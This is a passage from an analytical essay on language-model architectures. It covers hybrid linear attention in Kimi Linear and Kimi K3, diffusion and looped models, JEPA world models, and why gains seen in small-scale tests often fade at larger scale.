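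The most thorough comparison is Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It compares a hybrid model, which has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, with a baseline that uses full attention throughout. Both models have 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and were trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Kimi Linear |
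|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| RULER (retrieval and tracking in 128,000 tokens) | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| LongBench V2 (questions about long documents) | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| Average of the long-context tests | 52.2 | 54.5 |

The hybrid also cut the key-value cache by up to 75 per cent, because three quarters of its layers don't need one. It generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens in context.

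The gain in training efficiency was much smaller. In a preliminary test with 653 million active parameters, the hybrid's perplexity on held-out text was 5.65 and the baseline's was 5.77, a difference in loss of about 0.02. The baseline would need about 1.2 times the compute to match the hybrid at this scale, according to the Chinchilla formula, which is only a rough guide for mixtures of experts. With fifteen linear layers for each full one, the hybrid's perplexity rose to 5.82, slightly worse than the baseline's.

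Other teams have found similar results, none of which suggests a much steeper scaling curve. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fitted scaling curves to both kinds of model, and the hybrids had a lower loss throughout the range. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 compared with the best-known earlier form of linear attention, in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters.

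Developers can add linear attention after training. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) converted finished models of 4 and 7 billion parameters into hybrids. The hybrids needed about a quarter of the memory at 128,000 tokens and produced text about twice as fast on a busy server. If a finished model can switch to linear attention and keep its skills, the main benefit of linear attention is a lower running cost, not a new ability.

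Lower costs can still make more uses practical. By the previous section's estimate, keeping six months of work in an ordinary context window would take about 52 H100s. With a cache a quarter of the size, it would take 13, at a total of about $26 an hour. That is affordable for some jobs, although the cache still grows with every token.

### What released models use

Moonshot scaled its hybrid architecture from 48 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters in nine months. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on the larger model, describes a mixture of experts that uses 16 of its 896 experts, and a total of 104 billion parameters, for each token. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the model's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention. In November 2026, Moonshot replaced full attention in those 24 layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which lets each token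 attend to at most 2,048 earlier tokens, or about 0.2 per cent of a million-token context.

Kimi K3 is strong evidence that these designs still work at large scale. It scored 57.1 on an independent capability index, compared with 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Raschka points out that most of its changes make the model cheaper to run. The main exception is a new way of passing information between distant layers, which improves results slightly but consistently and adds about 4 per cent to the cost of training.

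Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which it released a year earlier. That gain includes the effects of better data and training recipes. So even though K3 has several new architectural parts, its claimed gain is no larger than the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the whole field.

### Diffusion and looped models

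Ordinary language models write one token at a time. A text diffusion model starts with an answer in which every token is hidden and fills in many at each step. It could write 1,000 tokens in 50 steps by filling in 20 at once. But it chooses the tokens within a step separately, so if a two-word gap could be "New York" or "Los Angeles", it might write "New Angeles". Using more steps avoids such mistakes but makes the model slower.

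Diffusion models have so far needed more compute to train than ordinary models. In *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2024), Nie and colleagues found that their loss fell with compute about as fast, but that reaching a given loss took roughly 16 times as much compute. The comparison is a little unfair to diffusion, because researchers can usually calculate only an upper limit on a diffusion model's loss. Diffusion models compare better on benchmarks, where LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie and colleagues (2025) trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, roughly matched Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. Inception sells diffusion models for fast programming, and Google has shown an experimental one.

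Looped models pass each token through the same layers several times, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues trained models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four passes, the models matched ordinary ones of up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. But four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion, so looping saved memory but hardly any compute. In controlled tests, looping helped a model combine the facts it had but not store more of them.

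That last result may reflect a real difference in ability. Reasoning inside the network might also replace some of the long written reasoning that makes today's models expensive. Hao and colleagues (2024) tested this with Coconut, which feeds the network's internal state back in as its next input instead of a word. On the small model GPT-2, Coconut raised accuracy on a set of logic puzzles from 77.5 per cent with written reasoning to 97 per cent, but lowered it on school mathematics from 42.9 to 34.1 per cent. RL has since greatly improved written reasoning, and a looped or latent model would now have to beat the improved version.

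### Predicting meaning instead of tokens

All these designs still learn by predicting text. LeCun's alternative, predicting compressed descriptions, is called the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns part of a video or image into a description, and a second network predicts the description of a part that it hasn't seen:

loss = distance between the predicted description and the actual description

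An encoder can make prediction perfect without learning anything by giving every input the same description. Researchers need extra measures to prevent this collapse. Next-token prediction doesn't have this problem because the tokens are fixed in advance.

The aim is a world model, a system that can predict the results of its actions and use those predictions to plan. Quanta Magazine traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 about carrying a small-scale model of reality in one's head. Researchers still disagree about what such a model must contain and how to detect one.

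The best-known result comes from Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it succeeded in about 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a model that generated video needed about four minutes. This shows an advantage for the compressed approach on short, simple robotics tasks, but it is little evidence that the approach would help with writing software or proving theorems.

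World models are also at an early stage. One founder in the field described them to the magazine Transformer as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They need far more data to improve, and first-person video of everyday tasks is harder to collect than text.

A second argument is that language models never learn how the world works. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* suggests that they learn collections of rules of thumb for predicting tokens, which look like understanding. The evidence is mixed. Transformer describes a small model that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello, yet built an internal picture of the board. Another network gave almost perfect driving directions for New York, but its internal map contained impossible streets, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee a sound model of the world. But neither experiment shows whether larger models trained on more varied data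 would have the same fault.

Sceptics have had trouble naming tasks that language models remain unable to do. In Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, argued that scale was not enough and pointed to a set of visual puzzles that had remained unsolved since 2019. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on those puzzles in ARC Prize's verified tests. Knoop could fairly answer that long reasoning trained by RL was one of the new ideas he had asked for. But as far as outsiders know, this method did not require giving up next-token prediction, which is what LeCun objects to.

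### Why small-scale winners fade

Researchers usually put more work into a new design than into the baseline, which can exaggerate the design's advantage. Careful tuning of the older optimiser, for example, removed much of the gain reported for Muon. Improvements also overlap, so a component that helps a plain model may add little to one that already has a dozen others. The separate gains of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.

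Some advantages of a new architecture disappear at scale because a larger model learns from data what the design had built in. Others depend on settings whose best values change with scale. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that as compute budgets grow, a mixture of experts should spend a larger share of its compute on experts rather than attention. The best proportions at small scale would therefore give too little compute to experts at large scale.

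Small tests can also miss a weakness. The Chinese company MiniMax released a very large hybrid of linear and full attention in January 2025, then went back to full attention for its M2 model that October. MiniMax said hybrids had matched full attention on standard benchmarks, but larger versions were worse at multi-step reasoning. Moonshot published Kimi Linear the same month and reached the opposite conclusion. The two companies used different kinds of linear attention and mixed them with full attention in different proportions, so both could be right about their own models.

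*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay et al., 2022) compared ten designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the best design changed with scale. The plain transformer was often not the best at a given size, but it improved most reliably as models grew.

### What closed developers might be using

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have little reason to publish a design that works. Google has confirmed that its Gemini 2.5 models are mixtures of experts, and OpenAI's 2025 open-weight models are too. Beyond that, outsiders must guess at the designs from prices, speeds and context lengths, which also depend on chips, software and profit margins.

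Kimi K3's scores suggest that a developer can get close to the frontier with a published design. They don't rule out better designs in closed models, which might reach the same scores with far less compute. The leading companies are also unsure that the transformer will last. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures, according to the publication Transformer. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

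### Proven gains and bets

Mixtures of experts have the best evidence of a large gain in training efficiency, but the leading open-weight developers already use them, so most of that gain is in today's models. Any further gain would come from finer tuning and greater sparsity, within the limits of hardware and data.

There is good evidence that hybrid and sparse attention save a lot of compute on long contexts and slightly lower the loss. The savings could matter most for RL on long tasks, which spends much of its compute generating attempts. If each attempt takes half as much compute, a developer can run twice as many with the same budget. I expect this saving in RL compute to be the main contribution of new architectures over the next year or two.

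Diffusion is intended to make models faster, and looping to make them reason better with fewer parameters. JEPA is the most speculative of the three, because its supporters are pursuing abilities they think language models will never have, and it has no results yet on the tasks language models do. There is no published evidence that any of the three has a steeper scaling curve than the transformer at large scale.

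A successor to the transformer with a steeper scaling slope would be worth more than all the other changes together, but the move from LSTMs to transformers is the only clear precedent in language modelling. Detecting another would take training runs over a wide range of compute, which few organisations outside the largest companies can afford. The first public sign might therefore be an unexplained jump in the performance of one company's models. The fall in OpenAI's losses in 2026 looks a little like that, but Anthropic's losses fell in the same year, and many ordinary improvements are a more likely explanation than two rivals finding the same secret architecture at once.
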